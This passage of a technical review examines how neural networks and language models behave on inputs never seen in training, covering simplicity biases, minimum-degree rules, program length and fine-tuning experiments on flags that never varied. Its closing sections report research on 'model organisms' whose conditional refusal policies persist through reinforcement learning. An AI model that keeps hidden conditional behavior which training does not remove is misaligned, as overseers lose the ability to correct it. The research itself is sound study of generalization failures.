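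Ziomek and colleagues note that Kang and colleagues also observed reversion in networks with layer normalization. Layer normalization enlarges weak features just as it reduces strong ones, so (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) also becomes (−1.2, 0, 1.2). This could interfere with reversion, but the normalized features can still point in directions that the next layer's weights map close to zero, which shrinks the signal again.

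They also suggest why networks with high-dimensional inputs seldom show the explosive growth the theory allows. Their proof of unbounded growth uses training inputs that all point in similar directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so such training sets should be rare. This argument is weaker for raw images. Pixel values are never negative, so two images usually point in somewhat similar directions unless developers center the data first.

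### Smooth activation functions

ReLU's sharp corner does not cause the growth, so replacing ReLU with a smooth function may or may not help. Rocha and colleagues repeated the x² experiment with two smooth functions, one of which was the sigmoid. The sigmoid levels off for large positive and large negative inputs, and the network built from it did too, at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These values depend on which hidden units remain active at each extreme and have no special connection to the task.

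GELU, a common activation function in transformers, resembles a rounded ReLU. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network's output usually grows in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and rises steadily on the other. In one network, 34 of the 64 hidden units had positive input weights and drove the output upward on the right, while the other 30 drove it upward on the left. In a further test, 14 of 15 networks grew in both directions. GELU therefore does not limit a transformer's scores, but most transformers also use layer normalization, which does.

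In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks extrapolated best when the activation function resembled the target function. For example, networks with quadratic activations could continue a quadratic curve, but only if they had two layers, because further layers produce higher powers. A designer would have to know roughly what the target function looks like outside the training data to choose a suitable activation in advance.

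### How training affects inputs it never included

The mathematics of gradient descent gives another way to see when an unfamiliar input will produce a strong response. In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that a network's final output on any input *x* equals its output before training plus a sum of corrections, one from each training example:

**final output = initial output + Σ (error signal of example n × similarity of x to example n, added up over training)**

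The error signal reflects how far the network's answer on the example was from the right one at each moment in training. The similarity term compares gradients. It is large and positive if the weight changes that raise the output on the training example would also raise it on *x*, and zero if they would leave the output on *x* unchanged. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the training methods developers use in practice, including Adam. The extended formula is approximate and describes the average result over random batches of data. It also requires smooth networks, so it covers ReLU networks only as long as no unit switches on or off.

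Guo and colleagues conclude that inputs outside the training distribution receive "weak or ambiguous corrections". They trained a network on handwritten digits and compared its gradients on digits with its gradients on the letters M, N, U, V and A. The similarity was low for every pairing of letter and digit. They also tested the network on printed digits. It recognized some fairly well and others poorly, and it tended to be more accurate on those whose gradients were more similar to the gradients for handwritten digits. These results are consistent with a fading signal, but the experiments measured similarity and accuracy, not confidence, so they don't test reversion directly.

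Corrections aren't always weak on unfamiliar inputs, as the formula shows for the classifier with two inputs. For a score of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the similarity between two inputs is the product of their x₁ values plus the product of their x₂ values. The training example (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 to itself, 3 to (3, 0) and 0 to (0, 3). Training on it therefore moves the score for (3, 0) three times as much as its own score and doesn't move the score for (0, 3) at all, which is why the signal grows on (3, 0) and is missing on (0, 3).

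However, an input that receives no corrections keeps the output it had before training, which is not necessarily the default answer. If w₂ started at 0.5, the score gap for (0, 3) would be 1.5, and the network would be 82% confident without any support from the data. Reversion to the default therefore depends on constants such as the last layer's bias, which every training example helps adjust and which affects every input equally.

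Guo and colleagues give a small example of a network's starting weights affecting its predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network with six ReLU units on the line y = 2x + 1, using inputs between 0 and 1.98. One unit was set to switch on only above 2, so it was never active during training and its threshold never changed. Above 2 it switched on and added its untrained contribution to the prediction, so the network was neither returning to a default nor simply extending the rule it had learned. Its error on test inputs stayed higher than that of a network whose units had all been active in training.

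## Which measure of simplicity predicts behavior on unseen cases?

A network's random starting weights can affect its answers on unfamiliar inputs. Random weights also provide the most direct evidence that networks favor simple functions. But a function can be simple in several ways, such as having a short description, using few layers or combining few inputs at once. Predicting what a network will do with a kind of input absent from training requires the right measure of simplicity.

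### Evidence that networks favor simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied small networks that read seven bits and output one. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion settings of the weights at random, with no training, and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest are some 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

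To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a list of its 128 outputs and estimated how well the list compresses. The function that copies the last bit gives 010101…, which compresses very well. All the common functions had low complexity by this measure. These functions also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that changed less when the input changed.

These measures are correlated, but a function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity, for example, has a short description, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. But changing any single bit changes the answer, so parity is as complex as a function can be when measured by sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which measure best captures the regularities in real data.

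Random weights show what a network favors before training, but not whether this preference explains its success after training. To test that, Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity in networks with the tanh activation function by giving them larger random starting weights. They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64.

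When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weak bias. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance.

Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions together still had more total probability than the simple ones. In the strongly biased network, the bias nearly canceled this growth. Mingard and colleagues predicted fairly well how complex the functions found by training would be by multiplying each network's prior by the likelihood. Weakening the bias also increased errors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

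This is good evidence that the bias exists and helps networks generalize. But the test inputs came from the same domain as the training inputs, and the training data didn't leave out any particular kind of input. The predictions were also about how complex the learned function would be, not what it would output on a particular input.

### The lowest-degree polynomial that fits

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make a more specific prediction in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They trained networks on logic functions but withheld every input of a certain kind, such as all those in which two particular bits are both negative. The networks could see every other input, so any error on the withheld inputs came from the rule the network had learned, not from a shortage of examples.

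In these experiments each bit is +1 or −1. Any function of such bits is a sum of products of different bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is that of its largest product. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

**½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)**

which has degree 3.

The minimum-degree interpolator is the lowest-degree polynomial that fits every training example. If several polynomials tie, it is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree where those sums differ. This rule always selects exactly one polynomial. Suppose two ±1 bits always equal each other and the label in training. Then x₁, x₂ and their average all fit, and the rule selects the average because its squared coefficients sum to ½, compared with 1 for either bit alone. If the two bits later disagree, the average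 gives 0. The minimum-degree interpolator therefore doesn't always rely on a single cue, unlike the networks in the digit-and-vehicle experiments.

The first case is an input bit that never changes during training. Suppose the correct answer is x₁x₂, but x₂ is +1 in every training example. The function x₁ fits those examples just as well and has degree 1 instead of 2, so minimum degree predicts that the network will learn x₁. If it does, it still outputs x₁ when x₂ is −1, but the correct answer is then −x₁, so the network is wrong on every such input.

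In the second case both bits vary, but the combination (−1, −1) never appears in training. Every training example therefore has at least one bit equal to +1, so (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 on all the training examples, where the left-hand side has degree 2 and the right-hand side has degree 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Seen in training? | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
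| (+1, +1) | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | No | **+1** | **−3** |

In the training examples, changing either bit from +1 to −1 lowers the answer by 2. The low-degree rule extends this pattern, so changing both bits lowers the answer by 4, to −3. An output of −3 never occurred in training, and it is far from the default answer, which would be −⅓ if the three training combinations were equally common.

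In both cases the network is biased toward a lower-degree rule. Whether this bias leads to familiar or unfamiliar behavior on unseen inputs depends on which inputs were missing from training.

### How well the forecast holds

Abbe and colleagues tested the forecast with 15 input bits, training on every sequence outside the withheld region and repeating each experiment ten times. In one task, the target was the product x₁x₂, and they withheld the inputs where both bits were −1. A transformer that could read all the bits at once learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. The forecast also held when the bits were arranged in a circle and the target was the sum of all 15 products of three neighboring bits, so that every bit played the same role. When the researchers withheld the inputs where three particular neighboring bits were all −1, the transformer replaced only the product of those three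 bits with lower-degree terms, even though this made the learned function less symmetrical than the target.

The theoretical explanation is clearest for a random features model, which is a network whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights. With *d* input bits, a typical hidden unit contains only a small amount of any particular product of *k* bits, and the square of that amount shrinks in proportion to 1/dᵏ. To output such a product, the network needs squared output weights that grow in proportion to dᵏ. With 15 bits, a product of two bits needs squared output weights very roughly 15 times as large as a single bit does. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it uses low-degree terms, which are products of few bits, wherever they fit the data.

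Abbe and colleagues proved this for functions that depend on only a few of very many bits, with a suitable activation function. The effect is weaker with ReLU. They also proved versions of the frozen-bit result for some networks without nonlinear steps. Their evidence for transformers is experimental. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac (2026) has since proved a generalization result for transformers learning low-degree functions, but the proof assumes an idealized learner that is biased toward solutions whose loss hardly changes when the weights change slightly.

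The exact minimum-degree rule can produce very large errors. Suppose the task is to multiply all 15 bits together, but no training input has more than six −1s. A polynomial of degree 6 or less fits the training data perfectly. According to a theorem by Abbe and colleagues, its average squared error exceeds 3,003², or about 9 million, even though the correct answer is always +1 or −1. Fully connected networks moved toward this polynomial but did not fully reach it. As the researchers lowered the number of −1s allowed in training, the networks learned less of the true product and more low-degree terms.

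Mixtures like this were common in other networks too. When x₂ is always +1, any mixture of the rules x₁ and x₁x₂ fits the training data. Such a mixture has the form

**(1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂**

where *a* is the "leakage", or the share of the higher-degree rule. The minimum-degree forecast is that *a* will be 0. Fully connected networks often had noticeable leakage, and large learning rates could increase it.

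Leakage also depended on how a transformer read its input. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers that read 16 bits from left to right, as most language models do, but gave them no explicit information about position. The task was to multiply the first two bits. Leakage averaged 0.55 when the first bit was frozen and was close to zero when the second was frozen instead. Adding position information reduced leakage in the first case to 0.17. So the forecast can change with the position of the frozen bit, even though a single bit has the same degree in any position.

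With a leakage of 0.55, changing the frozen bit to −1 makes the learned function 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 times the other bit. The output is close to 0 because two rules that agreed in training now nearly cancel each other out. If the other bit is equally often +1 and −1, the average training label is also 0, so someone who looked only at the outputs might wrongly conclude that the network had reverted to a default because its signal had faded.

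### The shortest program for a transformer

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) introduces a measure of simplicity for transformers, based on the length of programs written in a language called RASP-L. It is a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, such as comparing every item in a sequence with every other item. RASP-L leaves out operations that transformers can carry out in principle but have trouble learning, and each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one transformer layer. The paper proposes that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data.

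They tested this against minimum degree with a task in which each input had 20 bits, this time written as 0 or 1, and the correct answer was 1 only if all 20 were 1. Half of the training inputs contained only 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1 in training. In the test inputs, the 0 could appear only among the last five.

The minimum-degree interpolator never uses a bit that was constant in training. It would answer 1 on every test input and be right half the time, while the transformer was right 100% of the time. Zhou and colleagues explain the transformer's result with a one-line program that looks for a 0 anywhere in the input and answers 1 if it finds none. To ignore the last five bits, a transformer would have to learn an extra restriction that doesn't improve its fit to the training data. They note that the result doesn't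 hold for ordinary fully connected networks, so the same data can lead to different rules in different architectures.

Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case, because every input bit matters to the answer. In their own test, a transformer learned to multiply four bits, one of them frozen. When the input contained only those four bits, it recovered the true four-bit product almost completely. Once the researchers added a few irrelevant bits, it began to ignore the frozen one, as minimum degree predicts.

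This narrows the conflict but doesn't show that minimum degree is the better measure. Irrelevant bits also change the shortest program, because "look for a 0 anywhere" no longer works when some bits don't affect the answer. A program would have to specify which positions count, and including a frozen position might then make it longer. The two measures could therefore agree in that situation. The reply also used products of bits rather than the task on which Zhou and colleagues found the disagreement.

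The strongest evidence that program length predicts behavior on unseen cases comes from tests on inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues wrote short RASP-L programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a list without repeats. Transformers trained on short versions of these tasks also solved longer ones. In counting, models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150. Zhou and colleagues found no simple programs for addition or parity, and models trained on those two tasks did no better than chance on inputs even slightly longer than those in training.

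They then used the measure to choose changes that should improve results on one task and worsen them on another. For parity, they labeled the positions and had the model write down a running tally, so that each step needed only a short program. After training on up to 40 bits, every model solved 50-bit problems perfectly. For the most-frequent-item task, they added intermediate steps that look natural to a person but require a longer program, and performance got worse. These results are more convincing than an explanation after the fact.

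Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable in general. A researcher who can't think of a short program hasn't shown that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also say that they can't predict how far beyond the training length a model will succeed.

C-RASP, a more formal relative of the language, has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that whether a task can be expressed in C-RASP is a good predictor of success on longer inputs. But it proves that no general procedure can calculate how long the training inputs must be for that success. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) regards C-RASP as the most predictive framework known, but says that the inability to calculate this length leads to paradoxes, such as the theory predicting success on every member of a family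 of parity problems.

Even when a short program exists, training may not find it every time. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. They varied only the starting weights, keeping even the order of the training examples the same. All the networks learned to sort these lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks were unaffected, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero.

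The networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that needed only one could not. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain numbers that are closer together, and the one-layer solution couldn't sort consecutive numbers even in short lists. Random lists of 16 almost never consist of consecutive numbers, so this weakness had no visible effect on training accuracy. On the related task of finding the smallest number, however, the one-layer solutions worked better than the two-layer ones on longer lists.

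We therefore can't predict which solution will generalize by counting layers. Knowing the task and the architecture also isn't enough to predict which solution a particular run will reach, because Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training toward either one by changing the relative size of the starting weights in different layers. Their results don't refute the program-length account, because they used lists of a single length, whereas Zhou and colleagues mixed lengths in training and found that this was important.

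### Inputs with more than two values

Minimum degree is also less reliable when inputs aren't bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, repeated the two-input product with values of −1, 0 and 1. In training, at least one of the two inputs was always 1. The lowest-degree rule that fits is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a moderate learning rate, however, the transformer learned a function very close to

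**½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)**

which has degree 4. The formula looks complicated, but on all nine possible inputs it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. This rule fits the training data because when one input is 1, the product equals the other input, which is also the smaller of the two (or equal to it).

| Unseen input | Correct product | Minimum-degree rule | Rule the transformer learned |
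|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The transformer was still wrong on most kinds of unseen input, but its answers never left the range it had seen in training. "Take the smaller one" is simple to describe in words, and taking a minimum is a basic operation in RASP-L, so program length is a possible explanation, although the experiment didn't test it. A full explanation would also have to account for why Abbe and colleagues' transformer preferred x₁ + x₂ − 1 when the inputs were ordinary bits, even though "take the smaller one" fits that training data too.

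Some of the difference may come from training. Pushkin and colleagues trained until the coefficients stopped changing, whereas Abbe and colleagues stopped once the loss was low. The transformer hadn't settled after six million steps at the lower learning rate that had produced the minimum-degree rule with bits, but it was clearly not moving toward a linear rule.

The forecast held in some cases. When the correct answer was always 1 and one input never changed, a transformer learned to ignore that input, even though the inputs could take five values. A random features model did worse on the same task. With one common type of polynomial activation, it learned approximately 0.6 + 0.4x₁, which equals 1 when the fixed input, x₁, is 1 but changes if x₁ does.

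Pushkin and colleagues also proved that the result depends on how the data are encoded. When the values are encoded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, random features models again learn the lowest-degree function that fits. Ordinary bits are the special case with two points, +1 and −1. A prediction based on degree can therefore depend on how someone chose to encode the same information.

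### Changing the rule a transformer learns

*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) retested four of the tasks with bits. On the two-bit product with (−1, −1) withheld, a standard transformer had 100% accuracy on the seen inputs and 0% on the unseen ones in all five runs. Minimum degree predicts this result if only the sign of the answer counts, but it predicts the size of the errors less well. It predicts an output of −3 on the withheld combination, which would give an average squared error of 4 over the whole domain, but the measured average was 1.41. If the test inputs covered all four combinations equally, the network's typical output on the withheld combination was about −1.4, which is closer to the −1 of the "take the smaller one" rule than to −3.

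Another task combines three bits and withholds from training every input on which their product is −1. On these inputs, the minimum-degree rule gives exactly the opposite of the correct answer, with an average squared error of 19.25. The standard transformer's error was 15.0. The minimum-degree rule again predicted the direction of the error correctly but overstated its size.

Ma and colleagues then changed which rule the network learned by adding a mask, a set of adjustable numbers that encourage or discourage attention between particular positions. They set its starting values based on which bits the correct rule combines. With the mask, accuracy on the withheld combination of the two-bit product rose from 0% to 100%. Masks with random starting values didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in the starting values, not from the extra adjustable numbers.

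When the researchers built the same attention pattern into the transformer's ordinary starting weights instead of the mask, training largely erased it and accuracy on the unseen inputs stayed at 0%. This complicates predicting a network's behavior from its starting point, since two networks can begin with nearly the same attention pattern and learn different rules. The mask is not a general remedy either, because it worked only when its designers already knew which bits the answer depended on. Even with that knowledge, the error on the three-bit task fell only to 5.4.

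Training data can also override the bias, even when it doesn't directly show the missing answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict a row of cells that changes step by step. In one version, each cell's next value is the parity of three neighboring cells. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray removed the training signal wherever one particular pattern occurred. A polynomial of degree 2 fits the other seven patterns but gives the wrong sign on the eighth, so a low-degree bias would lead to the wrong answer. Accuracy on the hidden pattern did stay near zero early in training.

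But the transformers had to predict several steps ahead, feeding their own predictions back in. A wrong value for the hidden pattern then caused errors at later steps, in cells where the training signal was still present. Some networks used this indirect evidence to find the correct rule. At first, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on patterns that had initially failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

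Gray compared different kinds of training on another rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. All ten runs succeeded when the networks passed their exact probabilities from one step to the next. When the networks predicted only a single step, no run succeeded, and accuracy on the hidden patterns was about that of a constant guess. A mathematical check showed that this happened because single steps contain no information about the hidden outputs, while two steps determine them completely. In terms of the odds calculation, the two rules no longer fit the multi-step data equally well, so the prior no longer decided between them.

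## Do language models drop conditions that training never varied?

Small networks trained on logic tasks often learned to ignore a bit that never changed in training. A language model is in a similar position when every training prompt contains the same instruction. Suppose each prompt has the tag "lang: English" and each answer is in English. These examples fit the rules "follow the language tag" and "always speak English" equally well. The two rules call for different responses only when a prompt has a different tag, such as "lang: Spanish".

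Dylan Xu and six co-authors ran many experiments of this kind on production language models, usually Alibaba's Qwen 235B. They call the method behavior-compatible training because it reinforces something the model already does. They wanted to know whether ordinary training can remove an unwanted behavior that a model shows only in situations outside its training.

### How the experiments worked

At the start, the model follows instructions and answers in English or Spanish depending on the tag. The researchers then train it only on prompts with the English tag and test it on prompts with the Spanish tag. In the examples they highlight, the model already gave the expected kind of answer to at least 95% of the training prompts, and this share didn't rise during training, so there was almost nothing to correct about its choice of language.

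They compared four training methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on answers written by another model, usually OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini;
- self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers;
- two versions of reinforcement learning, which used different rewards.

They use "transfer" to mean a change of policy on the test prompts. The companion note *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* measures transfer time as the number of training steps until the original behavior falls to 50% on those prompts. The model also had to keep more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Otherwise a model that had stopped working could count as having changed its policy.

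Training on answers from another model, gpt-4o-mini, caused transfer most often. This is odd, because gpt-4o-mini followed the instructions in the test prompts, as did the trained model before training. The trained model therefore can't have picked up its new policy from its teacher.

### Constant flags and varied ones

Many of the prompts contained a rule and a flag that determined which half of the rule applied. In one setting, the rule was to write like a seven-year-old if *x* was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. In training, *x* varied but always stayed below 0.9. After training on gpt-4o-mini's childish answers, the model wrote like a child even when *x* was above 0.9. The same thing happened with a rule that depended on whether the year was 2025. Training prompts gave the year as 2025, and the model still followed the 2025 half of the rule when test prompts gave the year as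 2026.

Training on gpt-4o-mini's answers gave this result in almost all the flag settings. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples didn't prevent it, even when they made up 90% of the training data.

Transfer was much less common when the researchers removed the rule and gave the instruction directly, for example by asking for a formal style in training and a childish one in the test. To their surprise, it still happened in some cases. In one setting from the companion note, the training prompts asked for proper capitalization, and the trained model tended to avoid all capitals even when a test prompt requested them.

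A flag prompt mentions both behaviors, while a direct instruction mentions only one. To test whether this mattered, the researchers added a hint to some direct instructions, telling the model that other prompts might ask for the childish style but that it shouldn't use that style now. The hints made little or no difference. The researchers also raise the possibility that transfer is unusually easy when the training and test prompts differ by only a few characters, as flag prompts do.

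Varying the flag usually protected the condition, as the language experiments illustrate:

| Language tag in training | Tag in the test | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Speak English whatever the tag |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Follow the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Speak some kind of English |
| Spanish | English | Follow the tag |

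A model trained on English, French and German has to read the tag to answer correctly, and it keeps reading the tag when the value is new. A model trained on three kinds of English also saw three tag values, but it still answered in English when the tag called for Spanish. Its tag values had varied the dialect without ever requiring a different language, so the number of values doesn't explain the difference.

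### Small changes that reverse the result

Training with an English tag made Qwen ignore a Spanish one, but training with a Spanish tag did not make it ignore an English one. The researchers suggest this difference arose because Qwen had seen much more English than Spanish before the experiment. They call this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result.

In one setting from the companion note, the prompt's rule was written in Spanish and called for Spanish if a flag was 0 and English if it was 1. Training with the flag at 0 did move the model toward answering in Spanish regardless of the flag. This setting differs from the earlier Spanish experiment in both the language of the instruction and the use of an explicit two-way rule, so it isn't clear which difference weakened the preference for English.

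The language of the instruction also mattered in another experiment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model learned to capitalize but still answered in English. The instruction had kept the Spanish from carrying over. Dylan Xu and co-authors adapted this setup and found that Spanish carried over to the test prompts only if the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was also in Spanish.

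A model doesn't always ignore what stays constant in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model can learn to treat a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase as a condition for the behavior it is being taught. The behavior then fails to appear when the prompt or phrase is missing. The strength of this effect seems to depend heavily on the setup.

The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, also made a large difference. Suppose a high learning rate changes the model's policy in 100 steps. According to *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, a rate ten times lower would sometimes fail to change it in 6,000 steps, and in some settings even in 50,000, although a proportional estimate would be about 1,000. An experimenter who tried only the low rate could easily conclude that the model's original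 policy was resistant to training.

Transfer became less likely as the Qwen models got smaller. The researchers had expected the opposite, with larger models holding on to their original policies more firmly. They are not fully confident in this trend, because the best learning rate for this kind of training may depend on model size.

### An explanation from small weights

These results don't fit a simple reading of the odds calculation from the first section, in which examples that fit both rules leave the odds unchanged. Before training, the model followed the tag almost every time, so its prior strongly favored that policy. After training, it often followed the policy that had initially been much less likely.

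One explanation the researchers consider is regularization, which is any pressure toward smaller or simpler weights. They illustrate it with linear regression, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a model's output is

**output = b + w × flag**

where the flag is +1 or −1. The original model has b = 0 and w = 2, so it outputs 2 when the flag is +1 and −2 when it is −1. Training then uses only examples with a flag of +1 and a target of 2. The original model already fits them perfectly, and so does every other model with b + w = 2.

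If training also penalizes b² + w², these models are no longer equally good. The original has a penalty of 0² + 2² = 4, while the smallest penalty among them is 1² + 1² = 2, at b = w = 1. Training therefore moves half of the flag's effect into the constant b. This changes the output for a flag of −1 from −2 to 0, although no training example had that flag.

| Model | Flag = +1 | Flag = −1 | Penalty |
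|---|---|---|---|
| Original (b = 0, w = 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Smallest weights (b = 1, w = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores the flag (b = 2, w = 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In this version the model only partly ignores the flag. If the flag is instead coded as 0 or 1 and is always 0 in training, the term *w* × flag is zero on every training example. Setting *w* to zero then doesn't change the model's predictions on those examples, so a weak penalty will eventually remove the flag's influence completely. How much a condition still affects the model can therefore depend on how the model represents it internally, which nobody can tell from the prompt.

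The researchers doubt that regularization is the whole explanation, because it implies that training should gradually remove anything the training examples don't use, and the models kept most of their other abilities. A commenter similarly asked why a model trained on history facts written in capital letters would learn to write everything in capitals faster than it forgets science.

The example is also hard to apply literally because the companion note's experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A penalty on the added weights would pull the model back toward its original behavior, which was to obey the flag. If regularization is responsible, it must work less directly.

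The researchers also considered whether a model adopts a new policy when it "saves work". Always speaking English is less work than checking a tag, but if training sometimes requires German or French, the model has to check anyway. This explanation fits the results with varied tags. However, the researchers don't have an explanation for how training would cause this, and it is hard to say in advance what counts as less work when the training target is another model's exact wording.

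The other explanation is that ignoring an instruction sometimes improves the fit to the training data. A model that uses a formatting instruction might occasionally misapply it, and ignoring the instruction would avoid those mistakes. One could test this before training by deleting the instruction and checking whether the model predicts the training answers better. But this explanation can't account for transfer under self-distillation, where the model is already the best predictor of its own answers. The researchers also found no strong relationship between how the loss fell during training and whether transfer occurred.

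Their best guess is that no short theory will explain which settings transfer, because minor changes to the prompts or the training data can reverse the outcome. The trends they found are still useful, because someone who knows that a flag never varied in training has good reason to expect trouble when it changes, even without being able to predict the result for a particular prompt.

### Whether training damaged instruction-following in general

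Another commenter suggested that a model might ignore language tags because it has become worse at following all instructions. The commenter cited an experiment from *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, in which training Qwen3-32B on its own answers lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. The company explained that the model keeps changing during training while its training answers stay the same, so it is soon imitating a slightly different model. Training on a different model's answers could do more damage. The commenter added that mixing in ordinary instruction-following data doesn't rule out this explanation, since the model hadn't written those answers either.

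The researchers replied that they had seen many cases of transfer at a low learning rate, where IFEval scores held up well. They also made their criterion stricter, so that a model now had to keep more than 90% of its original performance on mathematical olympiad problems and FollowBench, another test of instruction-following, as well as MMLU. Self-distillation looked more effective than before by this standard, because it had done less damage to other abilities. The researchers' other main conclusions stayed the same.

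The objection still partly applies to training at high learning rates, where the companion note reports lower scores in many settings. The loss seems to be shallow, since training on about 40 olympiad solutions was often enough to restore most of the performance on olympiad problems. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* also reports that a little training in the model's original style of reasoning, even on unrelated data, undoes much of the damage. It tentatively attributes the damage to an unfamiliar style that the model picks up from another model's answers.

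General damage also doesn't easily explain the results with varied tags. After training on English, French and German, the model still followed the Spanish tag, though a model that had become bad at following instructions should have had trouble with it. Some general decline may contribute to transfer, but it doesn't explain why one kind of training preserves a condition and a very similar kind removes it.

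### A condition that survives training

In other experiments, models' behavior still depended fully on a condition that never varied during reinforcement learning. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave small language models the same multiple-choice science questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the start. An earlier account of the work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, appeared at a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

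The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach one model two policies, with equal numbers of examples of each. Under the "Alice" policy, the model introduces itself as Alice, answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B. Under the "Bob" policy, it introduces itself as Bob, refuses under tag A and answers correctly under tag B. After this training, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

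The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with tag A only, rewarding correct answers whichever name it used. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under tag A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% that the original model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, scored before any of this training. Its accuracy under tag B fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses to answer under that tag. Training with tag B instead led the model to answer as Bob and reduced its accuracy under tag A to zero.

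Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the policies themselves never change and training adjusts only how often each one appears. If policy *i* has probability wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ, and R is the average reward over all policies, the score that determines wᵢ changes at the rate

**wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)**

Suppose Alice earns 0.63 under tag A and Bob earns nothing. With equal probabilities, R is 0.315. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.315, or about 0.16, and Bob's falls at the same rate. They proved that the probability of every policy with less than the highest reward approaches zero. The calculation doesn't include what a policy does under tag B.

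Three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, gave the same result. It also appeared without the literal tags. When Alice answered science questions and Bob answered reading-comprehension questions, reinforcement learning on reading comprehension reduced accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

In another version, the policies differed by the language the model reasoned in, instead of by a name. One reasoned in English and answered only under tag A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under tag B. After reinforcement learning with tag B, which rewarded only the final answer, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95% of prompts with tag A, up from 40%, and its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%. Training with tag B changed the language the model used under tag A, but the rule about when to refuse still depended on the tag.

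Under tag A, a model that ignored the tags and answered every question would have earned as much reward as Alice did. But the fine-tuning had not included that policy, and it had taught the model to refuse under tag B whenever it spoke as Alice. In the Qwen experiments, the model could already easily speak English or write like a child under any tag. This probably explains part of the difference in results, though the experiments also used different models, training methods and learning rates.

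Varying the tag didn't help in an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. They built a model with six tags and twenty policies, each of which answered under three tags and refused under the other three. Reinforcement learning with tags A, D and F raised accuracy to about 60% under those tags and reduced it to zero under B, C and E. In both groups' experiments, the model kept using a tag that had varied in training. Qwen followed a new language tag, while this model refused under the tags that the chosen policy didn't cover.

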